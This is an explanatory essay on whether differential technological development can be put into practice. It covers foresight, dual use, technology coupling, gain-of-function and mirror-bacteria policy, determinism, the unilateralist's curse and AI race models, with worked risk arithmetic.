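# Can differential technological development be put into practice? The main objections and the replies

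## What does the principle ask for, and what must be possible for it to work?

Differential technological development is a principle for setting priorities in research and technology policy. It advises slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in *Existential Risks* (2002), a survey of the ways humanity might die out or permanently lose its potential. Recent interest has centered on synthetic biology and artificial intelligence. Hardly anyone would object to having a vaccine before the virus. The dispute is over whether people can recognize dangerous and protective technologies in time, and whether they can change the order in which these arrive while everyone else keeps working. Even if they can, giving protective technologies a head start might not be enough.

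People practiced differential technological development long before it had a name. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, traces what may be the earliest case to the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States era. They tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbors and taught threatened cities how to withstand a siege, hoping to make aggressive war impractical. Today, cryptographers are developing codes that should withstand a full-scale quantum computer, which would break much of the encryption now in use, and they want to have them in place before anyone builds such a machine.

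### Bostrom's two statements of the principle

Bostrom came to the principle because he doubted that bans would work. In 2002 he wrote that it is probably impossible to stop people from developing a feasible technology with large commercial potential. The world has many independent powers and limited surveillance, and some technologies need neither rare materials nor large factories. An imperfect ban is good enough for some products, such as ozone-destroying chemicals, because a few smugglers do limited damage. Bostrom contrasted these with self-replicating nanobots, hypothetical machines the size of bacteria that feed on organic matter and copy themselves, where a single violation of a ban could kill everyone.

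Bostrom thought people can affect how fast various technologies develop and perhaps the order in which they arrive, though he added that how much depends on who "we" are. So he proposed "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" while accelerating beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. With nanotechnology, he wanted defenses in place before many independent powers could attack. He expected a destructive nanobot to be considerably easier to build than a worldwide defense against it, which would leave a period of vulnerability. He even wanted superintelligent AI early, partly because it could shorten that period. In biology, he wanted more work on vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and as much delay as possible for biological weapons. He counted work that helps attack and defense equally as neutral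 for security, unless a responsible country does it.

Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks that giving up on bans for this reason is premature. He writes that the locks on his house would not stop a determined burglar, but he still benefits from having them. He would keep bans as one tool for carrying out the principle. That seems right, and it is compatible with Bostrom's reasoning, because a ban that some people evade still delays the technology, and delay is half of what Bostrom was asking for.

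Bostrom restated the principle in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), a paper on whether some future invention might devastate civilization by default. He changed the call to slow the "implementation" of dangerous technologies to a call to slow their "development". He also singled out technologies that raise the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss. The technologies to accelerate now include protection against natural threats as well as man-made ones. Bostrom also extended the principle to lesser disasters. He counts an event as devastating if it is at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade.

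He gave more reasons this time for caring about the order in which technologies arrive. Even if every possible technology will arrive eventually, the timing can still matter. Ideally, the protection comes before the threat. If it comes after, a shorter gap between them means the world spends less time relying on other countermeasures or luck. If the threat arrives later, society may also be better able to cope with it. And even if devastation were certain, many people would prefer it to happen after they and their loved ones are gone.

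Some of Bostrom's advice to researchers, funders, entrepreneurs, regulators and legislators is concrete. He advises against work on bioweapons. He also advises against work on laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium that could take less energy and a smaller plant, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for making nuclear bombs easier to build. He suggests thinking twice before speeding up DNA synthesis machines, and he recommends work on monitoring disease outbreaks and detecting secret weapons programs.

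### Risk-sensitive innovation

Bostrom gave the principle only a few paragraphs in each paper. The fullest peer-reviewed version is *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), by Sandbrink, Hobbs, Jacob Swett, Allan Dafoe and Sandberg. *Risk-sensitive innovation* starts from climate policy, where governments and companies have advanced low-emission technologies to limit the harm from older ones, and proposes doing the same for risks from synthetic biology and AI. Sandberg's chapter gives the rule in one line: "Leverage risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing."

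Bostrom divides technologies into dangerous and beneficial, so his principle would favor speeding up work on a better painkiller. Sandbrink and colleagues apply the principle more narrowly, to pairs of technologies in which one lowers a specific risk from the other. A funder who follows them only has to decide whether solar panels cut emissions from coal, not whether they are good for the world overall.

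Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues also came to make more modest claims for the principle. The original abstract of *Differential technology development* (2022), the working paper that preceded their journal article, presented it as a "responsible innovation principle", a rule for people who try to steer research toward socially good ends. A later revision called it one lens for generating policy options, which then need a broader review. The journal article also calls it a lens.

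In a summary of the working paper, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues distinguish three kinds of protective technology. One kind, *safety technology*, modifies the risky technology itself. Sandberg's example is the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. The United States began fitting these locks in the 1960s, but the armed forces resented them, were slow to install them, and by one account may have set the codes to all zeros. Sandberg takes this as a small example of developing technologies in a bad order, because protections added late often do very little.

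A *defensive technology* lowers the risk from another technology without changing that technology. Sandberg's example is the car airbag, but an airbag is built into the car, much as the lock is built into the bomb, so it comes close to changing the risky technology itself. A vaccine is a clearer example.

A *substitute technology* delivers similar benefits with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces fossil fuels. A sustained push can also make a substitute much cheaper. The price of a solar module, for example, has dropped by about 20% with every doubling of the total number shipped, so ten doublings cut the price by almost 90%.

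Nielsen is uneasy about the underlying assumption that the cure for technology is more technology, because it moves power toward the people who build things. Sandbrink and colleagues partly anticipated this complaint. They saw merit in treating methods and institutional design as technology too, or in extending the idea beyond technology.

### What has to be possible

To be of practical use, Sandbrink and colleagues write, the approach requires the ability to anticipate or identify the effects of technologies and the ability to intervene in their relative timing. They judge both "sometimes viable". Bostrom's 2019 paper supplies a further requirement. Reordering, he wrote there, does not by itself solve vulnerabilities that last for a long time, where good protection is much harder to develop than the means of destruction, or where attack keeps the advantage even once technology is mature.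 So the principle works only if:

1. someone can sort technologies in advance into those that endanger and those that protect;
2. someone can change their relative timing;
3. the better order lowers the risk by enough to matter.

Bostrom's image for invention shows why each of these is needed. He pictures humanity drawing balls from an urn, where white balls are beneficial inventions, gray ones are mixed, and a black one destroys the civilization that makes it. Bostrom concedes that differential technological development makes no sense if every color comes as a complete surprise. He therefore gives the balls textures that correlate with their colors, so that people can get a clue about a ball before drawing it. He ties some of them together with elastic bands, because progress on one technology drags others along. He also replaces the single hand with a crowd of prospectors seeking gold,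 glory and citations, so one who lets go of a suspicious ball does not stop another from drawing it.

Sorting does not always have to come early. According to the 2022 working paper, the approach can still be useful late in the spread of a harmful technology. The climate case supports this, since the world was already burning vast amounts of coal when the push for solar began. But acting late is possible only when the harm builds up slowly enough for people to see it and respond, which might not be true of a self-replicating nanobot.

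As for timing, parts of the sequence are fixed. Nobody could have built a telescope before someone could make clear glass. Sandberg argues that many other technologies develop slowly and independently of one another, which makes their order largely an accident of history. He sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long-range sea voyages, and thinks the reverse order would have prevented the great epidemics in the New World. (This assumes that the ships would have carried vaccine and that the crews would have shared it.)

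The principle is about *relative* timing, so speeding up every technology can still worsen the order in which they arrive. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) raises this worry about AI systems that take over AI research. They could accelerate work on both safety and capabilities, but safety is harder to measure and may therefore be harder to automate, so offensive capabilities could pull further ahead of defenses.

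Developing technologies in a better order must lower the risk by enough, and whether it does depends partly on the protective technology itself. Sandberg wants that technology to act directly on the problem and spread easily to wherever people need it. A technology that does both can still arrive too late or cover too little.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous technology arrives today, an effective defense arrives *n* months later, and each month in between carries a 0.5% chance of catastrophe. The chance of getting through one month is 0.995, and the chance of getting through all *n* months is 0.995^*n*, so the total risk over the gap is 1 − 0.995^*n*.

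With a gap of 24 months, the total risk is 1 − 0.995^24, or about 11.3%. With a gap of 12 months, it is about 5.8%. Halving the gap roughly halves the risk, and in this calculation it doesn't matter whether the defense comes a year earlier or the danger comes a year later.

Assuming a constant monthly risk is a simplification, and it probably understates the benefit of following the principle. Bostrom notes that a destructive technology may at first need special equipment and expertise, and may take several years to become easy enough for an average person to use. If the monthly risk is 0.25% in the first year and 0.75% in the second, the 24-month total is still about 11.3%, but shortening the gap to 12 months now reduces it to 3.0%, because that removes the riskier year.

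Real defenses don't have a fixed arrival date either. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) formally models a harmful technology that can turn safe at a certain rate, which may be lower when the technology is already in use on a large scale. Making the arrival random in the example above hardly changes the totals, which are about 11% for an average wait of 24 months and a little under 6% for 12 months. The dependence on scale matters more. If wide use makes harms harder to fix, holding back use shortens the wait for a fix, even when nobody can hold back the invention. Bostrom's older word, "implementation", fits that case better than "development".

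Each condition affects a different part of the calculation. A sorting mistake, for example, can change the monthly risk. Suppose a funder brings the defense forward by a year, but the research also teaches people how to build the weapon and doubles the monthly risk to 1%. The risk over the remaining twelve months is then 11.4%, about the same as over the original 24 months at 0.5%, so the earlier defense has not reduced the total risk.

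The length of the gap depends on how much control there is over timing. Suppose a government slows its own laboratories for a year to delay a dangerous technology, but laboratories elsewhere do most of the work that was put off. The technology is then delayed by only three months, so the gap is 21 months instead of 12. The total risk is 10.0%, hardly better than doing nothing.

The example has so far assumed that the risk drops to zero once the defense arrives, and whether the better order is enough depends on that assumption. If the defense only cuts the monthly risk from 0.5% to 0.1%, the total risk over the 20 years after the dangerous technology arrives is 28.6% with a 24-month gap and 25.0% with a 12-month gap. Getting the defense a year earlier still helps, but most of the risk now comes after it has arrived. If no defense ever comes, a monthly risk of 0.5% over 20 years gives a 70.0%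 chance of catastrophe. Delaying the dangerous technology by one year within the same 20 years lowers this to 68.1%.

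## Can anyone tell in advance which technologies protect and which endanger?

A funder who brings a defense forward by a year gains nothing if the same research doubles the monthly risk in the meantime. Funders can make this mistake because it is too early to know what an invention will do, or because they know what it will do but it both protects and harms. They may also judge the invention correctly but overlook a more dangerous one that it brings closer.

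### Ignorance

David Collingridge described the basic problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people could easily change its course, but they can't yet see what needs changing. By the time they can, industries and habits have formed around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. As one example, Collingridge cites an early British royal commission that thought the motor car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads.

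Sandberg gives the example of Pyotr Ufimtsev, a Soviet physicist who worked in the 1960s on surfaces that would not reflect radar. Officials told him that the work had no significant military or economic value, and military censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it in designing stealth aircraft. The censors had good reason to look for military uses, but they missed this one, perhaps partly because the theory was difficult to apply to a whole aircraft until engineers had fast enough computers.

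People also mistake dangerous technologies for protective ones. When someone asked Hiram Maxim whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, he answered that it would make war impossible.

Stories like these show that informed people can be badly wrong, but they don't give an error rate, because Sandberg chose them as examples of failure. Nielsen would like to see historical surveys of which technologies had surprising consequences, and until those exist it is hard to say whether Ufimtsev's censors were typical. Collingridge advised preferring technologies whose mistakes people can easily correct once they discover them. That advice is sensible for cars but offers little help with anything that could kill millions of people the first time it is used.

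### Dual use

Ronald Reagan's "Star Wars" program was meant to shield the United States from long-range missiles, but as Nielsen recounts, many analysts thought it would make nuclear war more likely. More knowledge would not have settled the argument.

Suppose that two countries have 1,000 warheads each, that a surprise attack would destroy 90% of the other side's, and that one country builds a shield able to stop 90 warheads. If the rival attacks first with everything it has, 910 warheads get through and the shield makes little difference. If the shielded country attacks first, the rival has only 100 warheads left to fire back, and the shield stops 90 of them. So the shield is most useful to a country that strikes first. The rival's generals can work this out too, and they may build more warheads or, in a crisis, fire the ones they have before they lose them.

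The same shield could save a city from a single missile launched by accident. Whether it protects or endangers people depends on who owns it and how many warheads the other side has, and both can change after engineers finish building it.

Nielsen has four more examples:

- A *second-strike force*, meaning nuclear weapons that would survive an attack and could answer it, exists to deter war, but it can also devastate a country, and some of it might be usable in a first strike.
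- A *brain-computer interface* might help people keep up with advanced AI. It might also give companies or governments a way to influence the people who wear one.
- *Vaccines* protect, but an army that has vaccinated its own side can release the disease. Nielsen still counts vaccines as protective overall.
- *Geoengineering*, deliberate alteration of the climate, could limit global warming, or it could disrupt the Indian monsoon and with it the food supply of a large share of humanity.

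Bostrom warned only against forms of geoengineering that would let random individuals drastically alter the climate on their own, so Nielsen is a little unfair to read him as calling geoengineering an obviously offensive technology.

When Nielsen discussed these cases with well-informed people, many denied that there was any ambiguity, but some said that brain-computer interfaces were obviously defensive and others that they were obviously offensive. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence and surveillance among the technologies that could reduce a broad range of risks. Nielsen suspects that few people today would include work on superintelligence, though he is gradually coming to think it plausible that it belongs there. He expects surveillance to increase risk by default. He wonders whether opinion simply follows whichever danger people are talking about, which in 2002 was nanotechnology.

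One reply is that these are the hard cases. Nielsen himself says that flame-retardant building materials and safer aircraft clearly reduce risk. Sandberg observes that people who disagree about whether a technology is good or bad often agree about what would make it safer. Sandbrink and colleagues' narrower version of the principle, which compares specific pairs of technologies, uses that kind of agreement. But it doesn't resolve the case of the missile shield, where people still disagree even though the comparison is between a specific pair, the shield and the missile.

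### Technology coupling

Bostrom compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn, where white balls are beneficial technologies and black balls are ones that by default destroy the civilization that invents them. In his metaphor, the balls can have textures that hint at their color, which means people can partly predict which technologies are dangerous. But elastic bands connect some of the balls, so developing a technology correctly judged to be beneficial can still lead to a dangerous one.

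Developing one technology can lead to another, which Bostrom calls technology coupling in *Superintelligence* (2014). His main example, in chapter 14, is whole brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain in enough detail to run a working copy as software. Emulation might be a safer route to machine superintelligence than AI that programmers design from scratch, because people understand human minds better and the copy would inherit human motives. But well before researchers could emulate a whole brain, they might learn enough about how it computes to build *neuromorphic* AI, which uses some of the brain's methods without copying any person. Bostrom thinks this could be more dangerous than either emulation or AI designed from scratch. Funding brain scanning and neuroscience could therefore increase the danger even if emulation is the safest route.

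Another link is between nanotechnology and brain emulation, also called uploading. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom noted that nanotechnology would greatly help with uploading. Anyone who wants emulation early therefore has a reason to speed up the technology that worried Bostrom most in that paper.

Coupling makes the sorting task much bigger, because one has to evaluate the technology itself, what its developers will learn while building it, and what other people will do with it. Bostrom doesn't think this makes the task hopeless. He advises thinking twice about DNA synthesis machines because of what they would make easier.

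### Virus hunting and gain-of-function research

Virus hunters collect unknown viruses from wild animals, hoping to spot the next pandemic before it starts. In October 2021 the US Agency for International Development (USAID) launched a $125 million program to do this, called DEEP VZN. According to BMJ Group, which published an investigation of the program in 2023, USAID promoted it as a way to improve defenses against diseases that spread from animals to people. In December two White House biosecurity officials, Jason Matheny and Daniel Gastfriend, privately advised USAID to shut it down. Skeptics in and outside the White House feared that the program could accidentally start a pandemic.

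USAID ended its virus monitoring program in 2023, citing "the relative risks and impact of our programming". Field work had not begun, and *USAID virus monitoring program gets canceled* (Fronteras Desk) reported that about 10% of the funding had been allocated. The program's opponents prevailed, but it ended too early to show whether they were right.

In gain-of-function research, scientists give a pathogen new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily. A policy that the United States Government (2026) adopted in July bars federal agencies from funding "dangerous" research of this type. Earlier rules relied on a limited list of regulated pathogens, but the new policy is based on the potential consequences of the research, as Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*. The funding ban covers experiments that seek, achieve or carry a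 substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making the agent more transmissible or resistant to treatment, and that "could result in significant negative societal consequences".

A biologist can often tell from the design of an experiment whether it meets the first part. The second part is a forecast, and critics have focused on that kind of judgment. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), quotes Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, as saying that the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thinks it is meant to chill all infectious disease research. Federal agencies had already suspended 40 projects in 2025 over possible gain-of-function work. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Other specialists quoted in Martonicz's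 *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) warn that the limits could leave the world less ready for an outbreak.

The policy makes some allowance for ignorance. Researchers must keep re-evaluating their work after it starts, and if they find that it may meet the definition, they must halt it and notify their funder within 24 hours. This is a reasonable answer to the Collingridge dilemma for experiments whose danger becomes apparent before anything escapes. But a scientist who fails to recognize and report unexpected danger can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years, so many will avoid borderline research, including useful work.

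### Do alignment methods also make AI more capable?

AI researchers have a similar argument about alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the first model learns to give answers that the second scores highly. Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues introduced a version of it, partly for safety reasons, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to the language model GPT-3 in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022). People preferred answers from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to answers from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Critics conclude that a safety technique made language models into good products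 and drew money into building stronger ones.

Christiano responded to critics of RLHF in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He argued that more ambitious alignment work needed a simple method to build on, and that holding RLHF back would have led people to underestimate their models for longer and made later progress more abrupt.

Evidence from 2025 makes the spillover look larger, but also harder to attribute to alignment research. In January of that year, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning had raised a model's score on a US mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. The training used automatic checks of the answers instead of human raters, and a variant of the algorithm OpenAI had used with human feedback. OpenAI's algorithm had itself come from general reinforcement learning research, so this is not clearly a case of a safety method being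 put to other uses. Yang Yue and colleagues, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), found that models without such training solved more problems than the trained ones when both had many attempts at each. This suggests that the training mostly made existing abilities dependable, but dependability is a large part of capability for anyone who wants an AI system to do a job unsupervised.

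Some spillover seems very likely, but nobody has a good estimate of its size, even in hindsight. Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues reported in *Safetywashing* (2024) that scores on many AI safety benchmarks rise with general capability. A funder can therefore better assess a new method by asking whether it improves safety in a model of fixed capability, and be wary if it doesn't.

### How sure does a funder have to be?

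Nobody needs certainty to act. Suppose that acting on a correct call brings a benefit *b*, that acting on a wrong one does harm *h*, and that the chance of being right is *p*. On average, acting gains *pb* and loses (1 − *p*)*h*. It pays only when *pb* > (1 − *p*)*h*, which rearranges to

*p* > *h* / (*b* + *h*).

To do more good than harm on average, the funder has to be right more than 50% of the time if the benefit and harm are equal, and more than 75% of the time if the harm is three times the benefit.

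A funder might hope to have a defense ready in 12 months instead of 24, when the risk of catastrophe until then is 0.5% a month. Success would cut the total risk over the 24 months from 11.3% to 5.8%, a benefit of 5.5 percentage points. But if the project only spreads knowledge of the weapon, so that the monthly risk doubles and the defense still takes 24 months, the total risk rises to 21.4%, a harm of 10.1 points. If these are the only two outcomes, the funder should go ahead only if the chance of success is above 10.1 / 15.6, or about 65%.

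The formula also helps locate disagreements. Two people could agree that DEEP VZN would probably have gone well and still disagree about funding it, because one of them expected a modest improvement in preparedness and feared a pandemic that would do nine times as much harm as the improvement did good. That person would need to be 90% sure the program would go well before supporting it. The formula's weakness is that *b* and *h* are also forecasts, so it could give almost any answer about a missile shield, depending on what someone assumes about the rival. It also compares only acting now with leaving things alone, when the best choice is often to spend a little money finding out more.

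### When foresight works: the case of mirror bacteria

Sandberg concedes that sorting is often unreliable, but argues that any one of three conditions can make foresight workable. The first is that the risk comes from a defining feature of the technology. People could tell that nuclear weapons would be more destructive than conventional ones long before they built any, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. The second is incremental progress, which lets people draw on experience with earlier versions. The third is that the technology spreads slowly, or reaches some places before others, so people can watch what it does and respond, as they did with cars. Sandberg expects foresight to be least reliable for general-purpose technologies, which would explain much of the trouble over AI.

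Mirror bacteria are a good test, because the warning came before the technology. Many of the molecules of life exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and living cells consistently use one form. In a mirror bacterium, every such molecule would be reversed. In December 2024 an international group of scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such bacteria might evade the immune defenses of people, animals and plants, as the National Academies recount in *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). Scientists had first raised concerns in 1992, according to BBC Science Focus in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026).

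The risk does come from a mirror organism's defining feature, the reversed shape of its molecules, because immune systems and the viruses and microbes that prey on bacteria recognize their targets largely by molecular shape. Progress is also incremental. Researchers have made mirror enzymes that copy mirror genetic material, but no one has made a mirror ribosome, the structure that assembles a cell's proteins and itself consists of more than 50 proteins and folded RNA. Nor has anyone built an ordinary living cell from scratch. The condition of slow diffusion is not met, since a bacterium that escaped might multiply without the usual checks on its growth, leaving no time to learn gradually from experience.

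People foresaw the dangers of mirror life before anyone had created it, and so far this has given them time. In November 2026, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues) put its possible development ten to 30 years away. No research group is known to be working on a mirror organism, though the EU, the US and China have all funded such projects, some as recently as 2019. *Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, reports that a UNESCO bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium. The new American policy counts the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research.

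David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, doubts the forecast. He told BBC Science Focus that the evidence that mirror bacteria would evade immune systems is weak. He says short mirror peptides have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics should work on mirror cells because they don't depend on handedness. Scientists can test some of these claims on mirror molecules without making anything close to a bacterium, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is offering grants for such tests.

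Perrin may be right, but stopping work on whole mirror bacteria would still make sense. Sebastian Oehm, who develops mirror molecules for medicine and co-authored a later warning, points out that the molecules are very useful and not very dangerous, while the reverse is true of the bacteria. Giving up the bacteria would therefore sacrifice little. If a needless ban did a ninth as much harm as a needed ban did good, then by the break-even rule a 10% chance that the warning is correct would be enough to justify a ban.

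Mirror ribosomes are much harder to judge. They could make mirror drugs cheaper to produce, so a ban would sacrifice more, and some scientists think they are nowhere near a functioning cell. But anyone building a mirror cell would need them. Gérard Escher, in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), argues for clear, narrow red lines over frameworks meant to anticipate every danger. Oehm wants the line well short of the bacterium, because a line just before the disaster leaves no margin for even a slight breach. Coupling seems to favor Oehm's position, at least if the line still allows work on the simpler molecules. He also warns that ongoing research is already eroding some of the possible lines.

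## Can anyone change the order of technologies while others keep developing them?

A red line against creating mirror bacteria holds only as long as every laboratory able to create them chooses not to. Many people doubt that such restraint can last when more money or military power is at stake. They expect that if one group holds back, another will do the work instead. Some go further and think the order of inventions is more or less fixed.

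### How much is inevitable?

Technological determinism here means the view that technologies arrive whatever anyone chooses. Its mildest form is Bostrom's *technological completion conjecture*, which holds that people will eventually obtain all important basic capabilities unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops. A stronger form adds that the order in which they obtain them is fixed, and the strongest adds that the dates are fixed too.

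The conjecture does not specify when a technology will be developed. Sandberg gives the example of Charles Babbage, who envisioned a mechanical calculator in the 1820s. Engineers had built most of it by 1991, even though workshops in Babbage's own day could probably have made the parts precisely enough. If a feasible machine can go unbuilt for 170 years, people have plenty of room to choose which technologies come first, so Bostrom can accept the conjecture and still care about their order.

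That reply doesn't work against anyone who thinks the order is fixed. But even then, differential technological development could change the time between technologies, unless their dates are fixed too. If a weapon has to come before its defense, the defense might still follow after one year instead of two. In the earlier example with a constant monthly risk, that roughly halved the total risk.

The founders of Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate the whole economy, predict "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever people choose now (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025, *The future of AI is already written*). They point out that inventors often arrive at the same idea independently. For example, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both discovered the modern way of smelting aluminum in 1886. They also note that the Aztecs and the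 Spanish, after more than 10,000 years apart, both had irrigation, currency, bureaucracies and professional armies.

Simultaneous discovery is good evidence that inventions come quickly once their prerequisites exist, but much weaker evidence that the prerequisites had to come in the order they did. It also suggests intervening on the prerequisites. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model two years later. If so, whoever controls the supply of computing power has some control over when such models are trained.

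The comparison between civilizations is weaker. Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* that Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but never on carts, and thinks handcarts would have been useful even without draft animals. The governance researcher Matthijs Maas has collected more premodern cases like this. He argues in *No True Scotland* that societies have more viable paths than people naively assume, but he takes seriously the worry that such cases may reveal little about modern technology. The wheel example counts against a fixed order, but it doesn't help a funder much because nobody delayed the cart on purpose.

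Drago also calls the Mechanize position unfalsifiable, since its defenders can always dismiss an unused technology as unimportant or not yet due. That is a fair objection to the completion conjecture. But Barnett and colleagues also claim that attempts to prevent a technology fail when it offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages, and this claim can be tested against history. They concede that delaying such a technology may be possible, which leaves room for Bostrom's principle.

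### Competition

*On Technological Determinism* (2015), by Sandbrink's co-author Allan Dafoe, offers a better explanation of why technology can seem to have its own momentum. Dafoe calls it military-economic adaptationism. People can invent and adopt many things, but a group that adopts something useful in war or trade gains on its rivals, who must then copy it or lose ground. The long-run result can therefore look forced even when individual choices look free. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe granted that technology only opens a door, but added that "it's military economic competition that forces us through".

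In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad argue that countries adopt new technology faster when the international system is more competitive, because their leaders fear attack or coercion.

If this is right, the competitive pressure to develop a technology should be strong for a weapon that wins wars within a year or two and weak for something like human cloning, which even Barnett and colleagues think would take decades to give anyone a meaningful advantage. Competition also favors protective technologies that are cheaper or more useful than what they replace, but it does little for those whose only merit is safety.

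### "If I don't, someone else will"

A scientist asked to hold back can answer that someone else will do the work anyway. This is an argument from *replaceability*, the degree to which someone else would do the work if a given person or group did not.

The history of the jet engine shows both the force and the limits of the objection that others will develop a technology anyway. Hans von Ohain reportedly ran his first engine in Germany in March 1937, and Frank Whittle, working independently in Britain, ran his in April. If von Ohain had given up, the first running jet engine would have come about a month later. The first jet flight would have been delayed longer, since von Ohain's design flew in 1939 and Whittle's in 1941.

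In a note to his 2019 paper, Bostrom replies that people who make this argument tend to overlook their effect on timing. If a scientist's work made no difference to when a discovery came, it would be a waste of time and money. If it does make a difference, even one month could matter, because a dangerous technology may add risk every month until defenses are ready. If that risk is 0.5% a month, cutting a 24-month gap by one month lowers the total risk by a little under half a percentage point. For a disaster that kills 15% of humanity, the least that Bostrom counts as devastation, that reduction would save more than five million lives on average.

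The part about wasted effort is less convincing. People do replaceable work for a salary, for prestige, or for influence over how the technology turns out. AI companies can argue that if a careful lab drops out, a careless one will lead. Bostrom doesn't address in his note this argument about who arrives first. Whether the argument succeeds depends largely on how much competition from the careful lab speeds up the others.

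Protective work can also be replaceable. A funder adds little by paying for a vaccine that another would have funded a month later. Sandberg expects more from understudied technologies, and thinks an unglamorous field is often a good sign.

### It takes only one

Some steps need just one person to take them on everyone's behalf, such as publishing a dangerous secret or releasing a new organism. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Sandberg described the resulting problem, the *unilateralist's curse*, in a 2016 paper. Suppose a step would be harmful, all the actors mean well, and each has an independent 5% chance of misjudging it and going ahead. With *N* actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

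1 − 0.95^*N*.

If each actor independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 40% for 10 actors and 92% for 50. Halving each actor's error rate lowers the chance for 50 actors only to 72%. To get it below 10%, each would have to be wrong no more than about one time in 500.

Scientists' errors aren't independent, because they read the same papers and can warn each other, so the formula probably overstates the danger in a close-knit field. But warnings don't always work. He Jiankui created gene-edited babies in China despite wide agreement among scientists that it was too early to do so.

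Sometimes a bottleneck keeps the number of actors small. Nielsen points to ASML, the Dutch company with a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips. In 2018 the United States pressed it to restrict sales to China. People in the industry told Nielsen that ASML's lead was surprisingly hard to replicate, and he guessed in 2024 that competitors might need well over a decade to catch up.

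The same arithmetic can help protective projects. Sandberg notes that a good project can go ahead even if most funders mistakenly turn it down. If each of ten funders has only a 30% chance of recognizing its value, the chance that at least one does is 97%. This is an advantage of speeding things up over slowing them down, because a new project needs only one willing backer, while restraint needs nearly everyone to take part. But it also makes mistakes about which technologies are protective more dangerous, since a government that wrongly thinks its missile shield is protective can build it without anyone else's approval.

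### Races

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a simple model of several teams competing to build AI first in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each of *n* teams has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of precaution *s* between 0 (none) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest skill minus precaution wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, so at *e* = 1 a team considers losing as bad as a disaster.

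Suppose no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. If a team trims its precautions by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more than losing, so the gain is ε*se*/*μ*. The cost is that the team, which wins with probability 1/*n*, is now slightly more likely to cause a disaster, a loss of ε/*n*. Teams stop trimming when the two are equal, at

*s* = *μ* / (*en*),

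or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. When the teams know each other's skill, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. With *μ* = 1, the model gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows anyone's skill | Everyone knows everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
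| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

More teams, more enmity between them, and more knowledge of each other's progress all make the race more dangerous. But an agreement to slow down usually requires each side to see what the other is doing. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can hinder trust.

The model also shows how competitors can use up the benefit of a safety technology by going faster. With two teams, full enmity and no information, the chance of disaster starts at 50%. If researchers then make every shortcut 20% less dangerous, a winner with no precautions causes a disaster 80% of the time instead of always. But both teams respond by cutting their precautions from 0.5 to 0.25 in the new equilibrium, and the chance of disaster rises to 60%. If researchers make shortcuts half as dangerous, the teams drop precautions entirely and the chance is back at 50%. It falls below 50% only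 if shortcuts become less than half as dangerous.

This is an extreme case, since the loser gets nothing and nobody can enforce a minimum level of precaution. With a binding minimum of 0.5, the same 20% improvement would cut the chance of disaster to 40%. So a protective technology combined with a rule about how to use it can reduce the risk much more than the technology alone.

People seem to behave somewhat like the teams in the model. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that being behind in a laboratory race made players more likely to choose unsafe development over safe development.

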